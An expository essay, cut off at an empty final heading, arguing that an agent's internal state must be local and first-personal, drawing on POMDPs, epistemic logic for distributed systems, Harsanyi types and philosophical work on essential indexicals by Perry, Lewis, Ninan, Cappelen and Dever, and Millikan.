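# Why an agent's internal state must be built from its own perspective, and why goals are not global information

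## The argument and the terms it needs

Economists, computer scientists and philosophers share a broad sense of "agent" as anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. To choose well, an agent needs some information inside it to act on. A complete and accurate description of the world, the same for every agent, is not enough by itself for either of two agents to choose well when they need different actions in the same world at the same moment. This can happen because they want different things, have seen different things, or are in different places. Economists met the problem in games whose players have private aims, and computer scientists met it in networks of machines that receive only their own messages. Philosophers came to it through the word "I", though some of them deny that there is anything special about it. Some mathematical results also show that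 agents with many goals end up with much the same internal picture of how the world works, whatever their differences.

### Two couriers and two doors

Two couriers stand in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a depot, which courier 1 has to reach, and the right door leads to a clinic, which courier 2 has to reach. Suppose both couriers follow the same rule, and its only input is the state of the hallway. Without randomness, the rule sends both through the same door, so only one reaches their destination. Choosing at random does not improve the average. If the rule picks left with probability p, courier 1 succeeds with probability p and courier 2 with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of successes is always p + (1 − p) = 1. If the rule also takes the courier's own destination as input, it can send each of them through the correct door.

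Now suppose both couriers want the same parcel, which is equally likely to be behind either door. Only courier 1 has seen where it is. A courier gets a reward of 10 for opening the correct door and 0 for opening the wrong one, regardless of what the other does. Either courier can look behind the doors first, which reduces its reward by 1. Courier 1 should go straight to the parcel and collect 10. Courier 2 would average 5 by guessing but can get 10 − 1 = 9 by looking, so it should look. Their best actions differ even though the hallway and the goal are the same.

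In this second case, the rule "open the door that has the parcel behind it" is a function of the state of the world and would earn 10 for each courier, but courier 2 cannot use it because it doesn't know which door that is. So "best action" has to mean the best an agent can do with the information it has. Among the rules that both couriers can carry out, the best one that treats them alike is "look, then open", which earns 18 in total. A rule that also depends on what each courier has already seen earns 19. The difference equals the penalty for looking, up to a penalty of 5, at which point courier 2 would do just as well by guessing.

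### The general argument

Suppose that in world state s, the best action is a for one agent and b for another, where a and b differ. Any function f of the world state alone returns a single value f(s), which cannot equal both a and b. So no such function gives both agents their best action. In mathematical terms, the map from (agent, world state) to best action does not factor through the world state, meaning that the best action cannot be determined from the world state alone.

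If an agent's action depends only on its internal state, then two situations that call for different actions must leave it in different internal states. When they leave it in the same state, the problem is called aliasing. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building that picks each action from its latest sensor reading alone. The robot does the same thing at every corridor junction that looks the same, even if it should turn at only some of them.

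This argument is simple enough that hardly anyone would dispute it, but it depends on the premise that the best actions differ between agents often enough to matter. Its conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. First, it applies only when both agents follow the same rule. The couriers could have different rules, one that always heads for the depot and one that always heads for the clinic, and each rule could take only the world state as input. The difference between the couriers would then be in their rules instead of their inputs. Second, each courier could hold the same complete map of the building, plus a single bit for its destination. The argument shows that an agent must contain something particular to it, but not how much.

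The two cases so far depend on differences in goals and observations, but agents can also differ in identity, or position. Suppose both couriers want both doors open at once and have seen everything there is to see, with courier 1 at the left door and courier 2 at the right. The obvious plan is for each to open one door, but a rule with only the world state as input sends both to the same door. A designer could fix this with the output "open the door in front of you", which works because "you" refers to a different courier each time, and that courier's location determines which door is meant. Philosophers call words like "you", "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when.

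It helps to separate the sources of difference because their remedies differ. Courier 2 can make up for a missing observation by looking or by asking courier 1, but looking will not change a courier's goal from the depot to the clinic.

### Terms

The table fixes the vocabulary, with courier 2 in the parcel case as the running example.

| Term | Meaning | Courier 2, before looking |
|---|---|---|
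| World state, or global state | A complete description of the world at a moment, the same whichever agent uses it | Parcel on the left; courier 1 has looked, courier 2 has not |
| Agent state, or local state | What one agent holds internally and acts on | The payoffs, the odds, and the fact of not having looked |
| Observation | What reaches one agent through its own inputs at one moment | Two closed doors |
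| History | The sequence of observations and actions one agent has had so far | Walked in, saw two closed doors |
| Policy | The rule by which an agent's state or history determines its action | "If unsure, look; then open the parcel's door" |
| Goal | Whatever ranks outcomes for an agent: a target, a reward or a utility function | The parcel, at the least cost |
| Belief state | An agent's probabilities over possible world states, given its history | Left 0.5, right 0.5 |

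Most of these terms have exact counterparts in the work of Kaelbling and colleagues. In the simpler of their two models, the Markov decision process, the agent's input at every step is the world state itself, and a policy maps world states to actions. The actions may have uncertain effects, but the agent always knows the current world state. In their other model, the partially observable Markov decision process, the agent lacks that certainty. After each action it gets an observation that depends only probabilistically on the new world state, and the policy maps belief states to actions.

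Their illustration resembles the parcel case but has a harsher penalty. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. Listening has a penalty of 1 and points to the correct side 85% of the time. An agent with one action left and no idea where the tiger is would average −45 by opening a door, so it should listen. It should open a door only when it is at least 90% sure that the door is safe. The best action changes as the agent's probabilities change, even if the tiger stays behind the left door the whole time. The couriers' break-even point is the same by coincidence. Opening a door that hides the parcel with probability q is worth 10q, and looking first is worth 9, so a courier should look first unless q is above 0.9.

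The definition of a goal does not specify where the goal is located. In the models of Kaelbling and colleagues, the reward function is part of the problem, and a designer can solve the problem beforehand and give the agent a finished policy. This is harder to picture for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and has limited memory and no outside view. The LessWrong post *an informal definition of goals for embedded agents* locates such an agent's goals in its model of itself. It defines them as the events that the agent expects to be likely, but only if it acts to bring them about. By this definition, a goal is already part of the agent's state. Some goals also refer to whoever holds them, such as "that my child be safe".

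### Global states and local states

The clearest formal version of this argument comes from the study of distributed systems, which are networks of computers or programs that work on a task by exchanging messages. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes n agents and their environment at a given moment by a tuple (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ), called the global state. Here sᵢ is the local state of agent i, and sₑ is the state of the environment, which holds everything relevant that is in no agent's local state, such as messages still in transit. A run is a sequence of global states over time, and a system is the set of all possible runs.

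This literature calls a policy a protocol. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, by Halpern, defines a protocol as a function from an agent's local states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The global state is not an input to the function. In Halpern's words, "what an agent does can depend only on her information". Designers, however, usually specify what the whole system should do. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses give this gap between the global task and local actions as their reason for studying what each machine knows.

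The standard small example is the bit-transmission problem. A sender must get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose any message in either direction. The sender sends the bit every round until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements in the round after the bit arrives and never stops. Fagin and colleagues give the sender four possible local states (0 or 1, with or without an acknowledgement received) and the receiver three (nothing yet, 0, or 1).

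Once an acknowledgement has got through, the global state is a single tuple that includes that fact. The sender should now be silent, but the receiver should go on acknowledging indefinitely, because its local state is the same whether or not its messages are arriving. Anyone who could see the global state would know that further acknowledgements are unnecessary. Having the sender acknowledge the acknowledgement would not help, because the sender would then never know when to stop.

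In this framework, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds at every moment indistinguishable to the agent from the present one. Two moments are indistinguishable to an agent if it has the same local state at both. An outside analyst ascribes this kind of knowledge, and the agent needs no mind to have it. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) ascribes it to a light switch, which in its "off" position knows that the lamp is not lit.

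Moses uses this definition to prove a theorem that makes the parcel case more precise. If some fact must hold whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must also know the fact whenever it performs the action. The proof assumes only that the agent's local state fully determines whether it performs the action. Suppose the agent acts at some moment without knowing the fact. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible moment, with the same local state, at which the fact is false. The agent acts there too, because its local state is the same, so the fact is not a precondition of the action.

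Moses's simplest illustration is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers in credit. Alice is in credit, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it has to turn Alice away even though the credit is part of the global state. In a less obvious example, four agents in a row each have a number, and agent 1 must print the largest. Agent 1 has 75 and hears from agent 2 that agent 2 has 100. Even if 100 is the maximum, agent 1 may not print it, because agent 2 could have sent the same message if agent 3 had 150. But if the protocol makes each agent wait for a number from its neighbour further down the row and pass on the larger of that number and its own, the same message from agent 2 is enough. What an agent knows therefore depends both on what it has received and on which runs were possible.

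The theorem covers absolute requirements. Courier 2 is allowed to guess, though guessing is worth less than looking. But cases where an error is forbidden and cases where it carries a large penalty both depend on the local state.

The modeller decides what belongs in an agent's local state. Moses's rule of thumb is to include whatever local information the agent may use in deciding what to do. Halpern suggests that a poker player's local state might include the cards in hand, the bets so far, any other cards seen, and some information about how the others play. A forgetful player's local state would contain fewer of the bets.

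### Private goals as types

Goals hardly appear in the bit-transmission problem. In distributed computing, as Halpern points out, a designer gives the processes a protocol to run and worries about lost messages and broken machines. Game theory is about agents with their own interests. Halpern connects the two fields by noting that a local state is essentially what game theorists call a player's type.

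*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) uses types as its central device for analysing games in which the players do not know each other's payoffs. For example, two firms may compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on through an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. Game theory had made little progress with such games, and Harsanyi blamed this regress.

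Harsanyi puts everything private to player i into a single list of parameters, cᵢ, called the player's type. It includes what player i knows about the payoffs, starting with their own, that the others may not know, and player i's probabilities about the other players. Harsanyi assumes that chance assigns the types before play begins, according to a joint probability distribution R*(c₁, …, cₙ) that every player knows. Each player sees only their own type, and a strategy becomes a function from that type to a move. This ends the regress because each player can calculate probabilities for everyone else's type from R* and their own type.

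In these terms, the couriers' first case has two types, depot and clinic. Both couriers can follow the same public strategy, "left if depot, right if clinic", and still each reach the right place, with only the input kept private. Harsanyi calls cᵢ both an "information vector" and an "attribute vector", since the same list can stand for what a player knows or for what a player is like. The formalism therefore represents the couriers' two cases with one object, which is convenient for the theorist but hides that only one of the cases goes away when the couriers talk to each other.

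In its basic form, Harsanyi's construction requires all the players' beliefs to come from a single distribution R*, as if the players had started with the same opinion and then learned different things. Harsanyi regarded this as an assumption, and extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not come from a single distribution.

### What a complete description can and cannot contain

The list of all the players' types, (c₁, …, cₙ), specifies every player's goals and beliefs, and a theorist can include it in the world state. One could therefore object that the rule in the couriers' first case failed only because its input was incomplete, since a complete description of the hallway would include the fact that courier 2 wants the clinic.

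The objection is right that a description can include courier 2's goal, position and entire memory. But suppose both couriers have the complete record and the rule "courier 1 goes left, courier 2 goes right". To follow the rule, each courier still has to know whether they are courier 1 or courier 2. They can't learn this from the record, because it is the same for both. The claim that goals are not global information therefore means that a global record can list each agent's goal, but an agent can't tell from the record alone which goal is its own.

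In most formal work this gap goes unnoticed because the notation assumes that each agent knows which agent it is. Harsanyi, for example, tacitly assumes that player i knows he is player i, as well as the value of cᵢ. Halpern and Petride (2007), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Global Function Computation*, study networks in which agents may lack this knowledge of who they are. They number the agents from 1 to n for their own convenience as outside observers, but the agents need not know their numbers, and several may share a name. If two agents are both called i, then "agent i knows that the task is done" has no definite meaning. Halpern and Petride therefore write their programs with "I", the name each agent uses for itself.

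In one of their examples, three agents form a ring, with inputs a, b and c. In every round, each agent passes all the information it has to the next. After two rounds, each has all the information it will ever get. If the agents know that the ring has three members, each can now draw it exactly. If they don't know its size, they can never rule out a ring of six with inputs a, b, c, a, b, c, because agents in matching places on the two rings receive identical messages in every round.

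Suppose now that the ring of six is the real one, and that every agent has a complete numbered map of it. Agents 1 and 4 both have input a. Each can tell from the map that it is either 1 or 4, but not which. They begin in the same local state and receive the same messages, so if all six agents run a deterministic protocol in step, 1 and 4 will always do the same thing. The same holds for 2 and 5, and for 3 and 6. The agents can therefore never elect a leader, because that requires exactly one agent to declare itself leader. Halpern and Petride credit Angluin (1980) and Johnson and Schneider (1985) with the general result that agents who may share names cannot deterministically elect a leader. Private coin tosses can break the tie by making the local states different, which a better map would not do.

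### Teams with one goal

Members of a team with a single shared reward don't differ in their goals, since whatever is good for one is good for all. A single function of the world state can then give the best joint action for the whole team, F(s) = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one entry for each member. Position still matters because each member has to find its own entry, and observation still matters because no member has s as its input.

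*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which Anne is going on holiday and Bob wants to borrow her apartment. Both want Bob to be able to get in, so Anne puts the key under the doormat and leaves. In the actual world state, the plan "Bob takes the key, Bob opens the door" would succeed. Anne knows this from her local state, but Bob has not seen the key, so in his local state there may be nothing under the mat. Because Bob has to carry out the plan, his uncertainty matters, and the paper's planner therefore checks each step from the perspective of the agent who will perform it. Anne's first plan fails this check, but it passes if she adds a step in which she phones Bob to tell him where the key is.

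A phone call is enough here because Anne can count on its getting through. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) discusses the two generals puzzle, in which messages are unreliable. The generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by messengers, who may get lost or be captured. Suppose General A sends word to attack at dawn and the messenger arrives. A cannot know this, so A will not attack. B can work out that A is in doubt, so B will not attack either. If B sends back an acknowledgement, B cannot know whether it arrived, and each further acknowledgement leaves its sender with the same doubt. Halpern and Moses proved that when any message may be lost, and neither general would attack without having heard from the other, no correct protocol ever leads to an attack, even if every messenger gets through.

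## What a complete description of the world leaves out

The two generals don't know whether the last messenger got through. A complete description of the world would include that fact, and either general could act on it. But the agents on the ring of six already have a complete map, and agent 1 still cannot tell whether it is agent 1 or agent 4. Philosophers have studied similar problems about people for decades, and they disagree about whether these problems have anything to do with the word "I".

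Much of the discussion goes back to Hector-Neri Castañeda, who in the 1960s studied sentences such as "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire", where "he" means "he himself". Suppose the editor reads that the holder of a certain lottery ticket has become a millionaire, but has forgotten that the ticket is in his own wallet. He knows that the ticket holder is a millionaire, but not that he himself is one. Castañeda argued that no name or description can replace "he himself" in such a sentence. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, took up this argument and called what the editor lacks a belief *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". A de se attitude is a belief or desire that one holds as being about oneself.

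### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Then he realised that he was the shopper with the torn sack, and he stopped and straightened it.

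A change in Perry's beliefs explains why he stopped. He would report it as "I came to believe that I am making a mess". But the explanation seems to fail when any other expression replaces the second "I". "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, learning that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as well.

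A description does no better than a name. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but learning that this philosopher was making a mess would have stopped him only if he believed he was that philosopher. The description could also have been wrong. If he had shaved that morning and gone to a different shop, but forgotten both, his belief about the bearded philosopher would have been false, while "I am making a mess" would still have been true.

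It is also not enough for the belief to be about the right man. Perry imagines mirrors at both ends of the counter, so that he sees his own reflection and takes it for the shopper on the other side. He points and says, truly, "He is making a mess." This belief is about John Perry, but it would make him walk faster.

"Here" and "now" raise the same problem. Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook would agree on which of its sentences are true, but could still disagree about which lake they were standing beside. A professor who wants to be on time for a meeting may believe all morning that it starts at noon, but he sits still until he comes to believe that it starts *now*. Perry calls such words essential indexicals because replacing them either destroys the explanation of the person's behavior or requires a further assumption that contains the same indexical.

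The supermarket story is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Inessential Indexical* (Cappelen and Dever, 2013) retells it with a narrator who is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. The narrator keeps passing Superman in the aisles. Eventually he realises that Superman is Clark Kent, stops looking, and tells Superman to clean up. As in Perry's story, a new belief changes his behaviour, but this belief is not about himself. Philosophers have long known that a rational person can believe something of a man under one name and not under another. Perry's shopper could be another case of this, in which one of the two ways of thinking of the man is "I".

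In *De Se Attitudes and Action*, Ninan (2019) accepts this criticism but defends the importance of the first person. A defender of Perry could reply that the narrator acts only because Superman is standing in front of *him*, which brings an indexical back in. But that reply relies on a claim about what all action requires, which the story of the sugar does not establish.

### Ignorance that no fact removes

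In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum distinguish two arguments based on these cases. In an argument from ignorance, someone knows every relevant fact about the world and still has something to learn. In an argument from difference, two people, or one person at two times, agree on the facts but differ in a way that shows in what they do. The shopper is an example of both, which is partly why it is hard to say what his case proves.

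*Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), an earlier paper by Perry, describes a purer case of ignorance. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he will not know who or where he is until he can say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "This place is aisle five, floor six".

According to Lewis, reading narrows down which possible world Lingens lives in, but does not locate him within it. Lingens can still conclude that he is Lingens if he works out from the books that exactly one person in the world is looking at shelves like the ones in front of him, and that this person is Lingens. But to do this he has to combine the books with what he sees, which is already information about the place he sees it from.

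Lewis rules out even this option with his example of two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every fact about their world, including that one god lives on each mountain, but neither knows which of the two he is. If the manna-throwing god found out, he would learn something. He already knew every fact about the world, so what he learned cannot be one of those facts.

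The argument works only if the gods' situation is possible. Lewis thinks it surely is, and suggests that the gods might have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, so that nothing they see shows where they are. Robert Stalnaker thinks it is impossible because, on his account, anyone who does not know where he is must also be ignorant of some ordinary fact about the world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that strange cases are hard to avoid here. If Lingens thinks of himself as the bearded man in a plaid shirt reading a biography of Lingens, he could learn where he is from an ordinary fact about where that man is. To keep ordinary facts from helping, the case has to leave open the possibility that a different man in another library fits the same description. People reasonably wonder how far to trust their intuitions about such cases.

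The ring of six avoids this worry because its agents are simple machines and its conclusion rests on a proof rather than an intuition. But the proof works because agents 1 and 4, unlike Lewis's gods, are in situations that are exactly alike.

The example of the gods is also poor evidence about action. One god throws manna and the other throws thunderbolts, though neither knows which god he is. They have the same knowledge of the world but behave differently. If the case is possible at all, it gives some support to the view that a difference in behaviour need not come from a difference in belief.

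### Two hikers and a bear

Perry's 1977 paper also gives an example without amnesia. A bear is about to attack one of two hikers. Both hikers have the same correct belief about which of them it is about to attack, and neither is confused about who is who. The hiker in danger curls into a ball, and the other runs for help.

This case is more directly about action than the case of the gods, because we have to explain why the hikers act differently. Neither hiker lacks relevant information, so telling them more would not make them act alike. Such cases are also common, because the same problem arises whenever two people agree about a situation but respond to it from different places within it.

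The example still needs an argument, since two people can behave differently for many reasons. Ninan supplies one by showing that five plausible assumptions together predict the wrong behaviour. He calls the hikers Al and Betty, with the bear chasing Al. The assumptions, slightly reordered, are these:

1. To have a belief or a desire is to stand in a relation to a proposition, and that proposition alone determines which belief or desire it is.
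2. Propositions are absolute. If a proposition is true for one person, it is true for everyone.
3. Beliefs are fine-grained. If a rational person who understands two sentences can accept one and reject the other, the sentences express different beliefs.
4. Propositions are shareable. If one person can believe or desire a proposition, then in general so can anyone else.
5. People predict actions from general laws, which link having certain beliefs and desires to having a motive for a certain action, other things being equal.

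Al has a belief that he would express as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and he wants the bear to leave, so anyone would expect him to roll up. By the fifth assumption, this expectation rests on a law that, necessarily, whoever has this belief and this desire will have a motive to roll up in a ball, other things being equal. The phrase "other things being equal" excludes people who are irrational or weak-willed, or who have a better way to get rid of the bear.

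The first and fourth assumptions allow Betty to have the same belief and desire as Al. The second requires her belief to be true in the same circumstances as his, namely if the bear will leave when *Al* rolls up. She might express it as "If you roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", or "If Al rolls up, the bear will leave", or "If the man in the red hat rolls up, the bear will leave". The third assumption makes these three different beliefs, so a defender of the theory may choose which of them is the same as Al's, but none would give Betty a motive to roll up herself, since she knows that she is not Al. The law predicts that she will roll up, so the law is false, and so is at least one of the assumptions.

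As in the couriers' first case, a law that takes only absolute contents as input gives both hikers the same action, but they need to act differently.

A sceptic could try to build the same problem without "I", as was done with the shopper. Ninan constructs the best attempt he can. Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes that it is in Elmira, so he has a motive to go there. Suppose that Diane shares his desire and believes that Samuel Clemens's grave is in Elmira, which is true in the same circumstances as Carl's belief because Clemens was Twain. If she also believes that Twain's grave is in Poughkeepsie, she will go there instead, and the law about Carl seems to fail as well.

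But this time the defender can choose a different belief. Diane could also believe "Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira", and someone with that belief and Carl's desire does have a motive to go there. If that is the belief she shares with Carl, the law still holds. The defender couldn't do this for Betty, because every belief she can have that is true in the same circumstances as Al's leaves her without his motive. Ninan thinks it plausible, but doesn't claim to have proved, that many de se beliefs are distinctive because another person can have a belief with the same truth conditions, or one with the same power to motivate, but not one with both.

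Dropping any of the five assumptions would block the argument. Followers of Gottlob Frege drop the fourth and hold that only Al can believe what he believes about himself. Perry admits he has no decisive argument against such private propositions, but he rejects them because he believes in a single common world and doesn't think these cases require adding private perspectives to it.

### Two ways to repair the theory

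Lewis gives up the second assumption. On his account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Al ascribes to himself the property of being chased by a bear. Betty could ascribe the same property to herself, but does not. Ordinary beliefs about the world work the same way: to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. The same account applies to desires.

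An equivalent formulation uses centred worlds, which are triples ⟨w, t, i⟩ of a possible world w, a time t and an individual i who exists in w at t. An ordinary proposition corresponds to the set P of possible worlds in which it is true. In the space of centred worlds, it becomes the set of all triples whose world is in P, so it cannot distinguish between times or individuals in the same world.

Suppose Al and Betty both live in world w. If w is in P, the set contains both ⟨w, t, Al⟩ and ⟨w, t, Betty⟩, and if w is not in P, it contains neither. So no proposition about the world, or combination of them, can distinguish the two hikers. The property of being chased by a bear can, because its set contains ⟨w, t, Al⟩ but not ⟨w, t, Betty⟩. Each of the two gods has ruled out every world but one, but still has two possible positions left in that world.

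If the contents of beliefs are properties, Ninan's law becomes true. It then covers everyone who believes that the bear will leave if *they themselves* roll up. Betty can share Al's belief in this sense, but then her belief is about herself, and it makes sense for her to roll up.

Perry keeps absolute propositions but gives up the idea that the proposition someone believes explains their action. He distinguishes what a person believes from the state of mind in which they believe it. He calls this state of mind a "belief state", though he does not mean an agent's probabilities over world states. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state of mind and will look in their own cart, but each believes a different proposition because each belief is about a different person. The state of mind works like a function from a person and a time to the proposition that the person believes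 by being in that state at that time.

In the 1977 paper, Perry illustrates this with Heimson, a slightly mad man who thinks he is David Hume. When Hume thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", he is right, and when Heimson thinks it, he is wrong. They cannot believe the same absolute proposition, because then both would be right or both wrong. But they are in the same state of mind, and so would behave in the same way.

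Perry's account also explains why memory needs upkeep. The professor thinks "The meeting will begin" before noon, "The meeting is beginning" at noon, and "The meeting has begun" afterwards. He believes the same thing about noon throughout, but to keep believing it he has to change his state of mind, and these states lead him in turn to prepare, move and apologise. Rip Van Winkle slept for twenty years and woke up in the same states of mind, so most of what he believed about himself had become false.

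Ninan sees less disagreement between Lewis and Perry than their terminology suggests. Both hold that the state that explains an action is not a relation to an absolute proposition. They differ on whether to call that state a belief. The choice matters for communication, because a property does not pass from one person to another as a fact does. If Betty accepted the content of Al's belief unchanged, she would come to think that the bear was chasing her. Stalnaker raised this as an objection to Lewis, and defenders of centred worlds have since developed accounts of how people could communicate with such contents.

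### François ducks

Neither repair is necessary if the difference between the hikers is not in their beliefs. Cappelen and Dever (2017) take this position in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, which restates and extends the case made in their book. They argue against the strong claim that an explanation of an action is always incomplete if it leaves out indexical thoughts. One possible action that can be completely explained without "I" would refute this claim.

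Cappelen and Dever give the example of François, who is about to be shot at. He believes that someone is about to shoot François. He wants François to stay unhurt. He believes that if François ducks under the table, the shot will miss him. So François ducks. They see nothing missing from this explanation.

The hikers' problem returns when Joel Smith, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* (2024), adds a bystander, Anais, who has the same two beliefs and the same desire as François but runs for help. Cappelen and Dever answer that François and Anais differ in what they can do. Each agent has an inventory of available actions, and an intention leads to action if it matches an entry in that inventory and otherwise does not. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's. Ofra Magidor makes much the same point about running.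 Hard-wired differences between bodies can lead two people with the same beliefs to do different things, so Jack lifts Jack's legs and Jill lifts Jill's.

Ninan objected that this describes the action too narrowly. Only François can perform the action "François ducks", but both he and Anais can perform the ordinary action of ducking. The actions available to them therefore do not explain why only one of them ducks.

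Cappelen and Dever reply that every theory must specify which descriptions of actions its laws are meant to predict. For example, two people with the same beliefs and desires need not both do something dangerous, because one of them may be in a more dangerous place. Their own law is that people with the same beliefs, desires and available actions will act alike. In a footnote, they also agree that if we group people by the contents of their beliefs and desires, leaving out any mention of the agent, we can predict their actions under descriptions that also leave out the agent. They call this a natural pattern to expect.

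That footnote is a substantial concession, because taking François out of "someone is about to shoot François" leaves "someone is about to shoot x", which is the kind of property that Lewis says people ascribe to themselves. To find the pattern, one also has to know whose beliefs they are, so as to take out the right name, "François" for François and "Anais" for Anais. An outside theorist knows this, but whether the agent must also represent it remains in dispute.

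Stephan Torre raised a different objection to the inventory. Suppose Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. "François ducks" is then an action available to her, and she has every reason to do it, but she will still run for help. Torre argues that she lacks the first-person belief that this action is one of *her own* available actions. Simon Prosser has given a related argument.

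Cappelen and Dever accept that Anais would not act, but deny that acting requires a belief in one's own ability. Someone far into an ultramarathon may be convinced that she cannot finish, but keep running because she wants to finish, and succeed. François might likewise duck without believing that he can. He and Anais would then have all the same beliefs and desires, including first-person ones, but still act differently. Cappelen and Dever suggest that habit explains the difference. Infants flail about, stumble on things they can do, and become disposed to do them again, without needing to believe that they can. Anais has never developed the habit of using magic.

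This reply may well succeed against Torre, but it does so by finding another internal difference between the two agents. Whether François ducks because of a thought or a trained disposition, the cause belongs to him, and the shared description of the room does not supply it.

### Must an intention mention the person who has it?

José Luis Bermúdez tried to prove the strong claim directly. He argues that a set of beliefs and desires cannot fully explain an action if someone could have all of them and still not act. Someone could have all of François's thoughts about François and still not duck, because he believes that he is not François. So an explanation without "I" is incomplete.

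The first step relies on too strict a standard for explanation. A thirsty person who sees a full glass of water may be unable to pick it up because they are tied to a chair, but thirst can still explain why people pick up glasses. Explanations of actions hold under normal conditions. Cappelen and Dever add that a bizarre belief can stop any action. Someone who thought that lifting the glass would cause the torture of everyone on Earth would leave it on the table, but ordinary drinkers don't need a belief about torture to lift theirs. Bermúdez could limit his principle to normal conditions, but he would then have to show that being wrong about who one is counts as normal.

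Cappelen and Dever also give an example to which the argument does not apply. Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that closing the door will make her safe, and he wants her to be unhurt. He closes the door. None of these thoughts is about Herman, so failing to recognize himself under some name cannot stop him from acting. The example is convincing on this point, but it doesn't explain why Herman closes the door and a neighbour across the street with the same three thoughts does not. That explanation has to include where Herman is and what he can reach.

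Matthew Babb and others locate the first person in intention. They hold that practical reasoning is about what one will do oneself, and that it ends in an intention only one's own action can satisfy. On this view, François must intend that *he himself* duck, not just that François duck, since he could in principle carry out the latter intention by having someone push him. Smith's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points to a third possibility, in which the content of the intention is simply "to duck", with no subject. Such an intention needs no "I", because only the person who has it can act on it directly.

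Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, first published in 1990, had already developed such a view. She agrees with Perry that people need a special way of thinking of themselves in order to act. She denies that this way of thinking is indexical, because an interpreter has to use the context to find out what an indexical refers to. If a postcard arrives with the words "I am having a good time" and an illegible signature, the reader does not know who is having a good time. People do not have to interpret their own thoughts about themselves in this way. Millikan's inner term for herself, which she writes "@RM", is a name that always refers to Ruth Millikan, and she never has to check whose head it is in.

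The name is special because it is connected to her abilities. When she thinks of a person under that name, she knows how to move that person directly. Millikan calls this an active self-name, and asks what knowing how to do something has to do with indexicality. Daniel Morgan has used Millikan's idea against Bermúdez. If François thinks of François with his active self-name, then the doubt that is supposed to stop him, "I am not François", becomes the thought that he is not himself, and it is unclear whether anyone could think that.

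Millikan suspects that most intentions don't contain even this name. She compares them to the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to nectar. The dance indicates the direction of the nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of it stands for the hive or the sun, and no change to it would make it about the moon instead. Similarly, someone walking towards a church can see where it is relative to them without seeing any part of their own body. Their intentions guide no one else's actions, so the intentions don't have to specify whose actions they guide.

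So Millikan and Perry disagree mainly about how to classify what drives action. On both accounts, two people who agree on every fact about the world can differ in what moves them, because each is related to one of the people in it in a way that the facts do not capture.

### Why "now" is the harder case

A name can replace "I" in thought because each thinker is the same person throughout life, but "now" refers to a different time at every moment. Morgan concludes that the sceptics are wrong about "now" even if they are right about "I". He rejects Bermúdez's argument about the self but accepts a parallel argument about time, because no fixed name for a time could replace "now" in thought. If the professor called noon "T" in his own mental language, he could believe all morning that the meeting starts at T, and he would still have to realise that T had come.

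Morgan's argument also relies on the principle that an explanation is incomplete if someone could have all the attitudes in it and not act. The thirsty person tied to the chair is still a counterexample to that principle.

Millikan answers the underlying point about time with the example of a beaver that slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers of danger. The time of the slap represents the time of the danger. She compares this to a full-scale drawing, in which a centimetre of paper represents a centimetre of cloth. The drawing is not indexical, and nobody has to work out which centimetre of cloth each centimetre of paper represents. In the same way, the professor's thought that the meeting is starting represents the time of the meeting by occurring at that time. If he has the thought too early and has it again later, he has had two different thoughts.

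Whoever is right about the label, something has to change inside the professor between 11:59 and noon. The sentence "The meeting starts at noon" is true at both times, so a fixed rule whose only input is such sentences cannot keep him in his chair at 11:59 and get him out of it at noon. He also needs an input that changes with the time, such as the sight of a clock.

This is easy to overlook in formal models. In a Markov decision process, the agent receives each world state at the moment it describes, so the agent knows the present time from when its input arrives. If the designer instead gave it a complete record of every moment from the beginning of the world to the end, it would have far more information but would no longer know what time it was.

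### What still ties the description to one body

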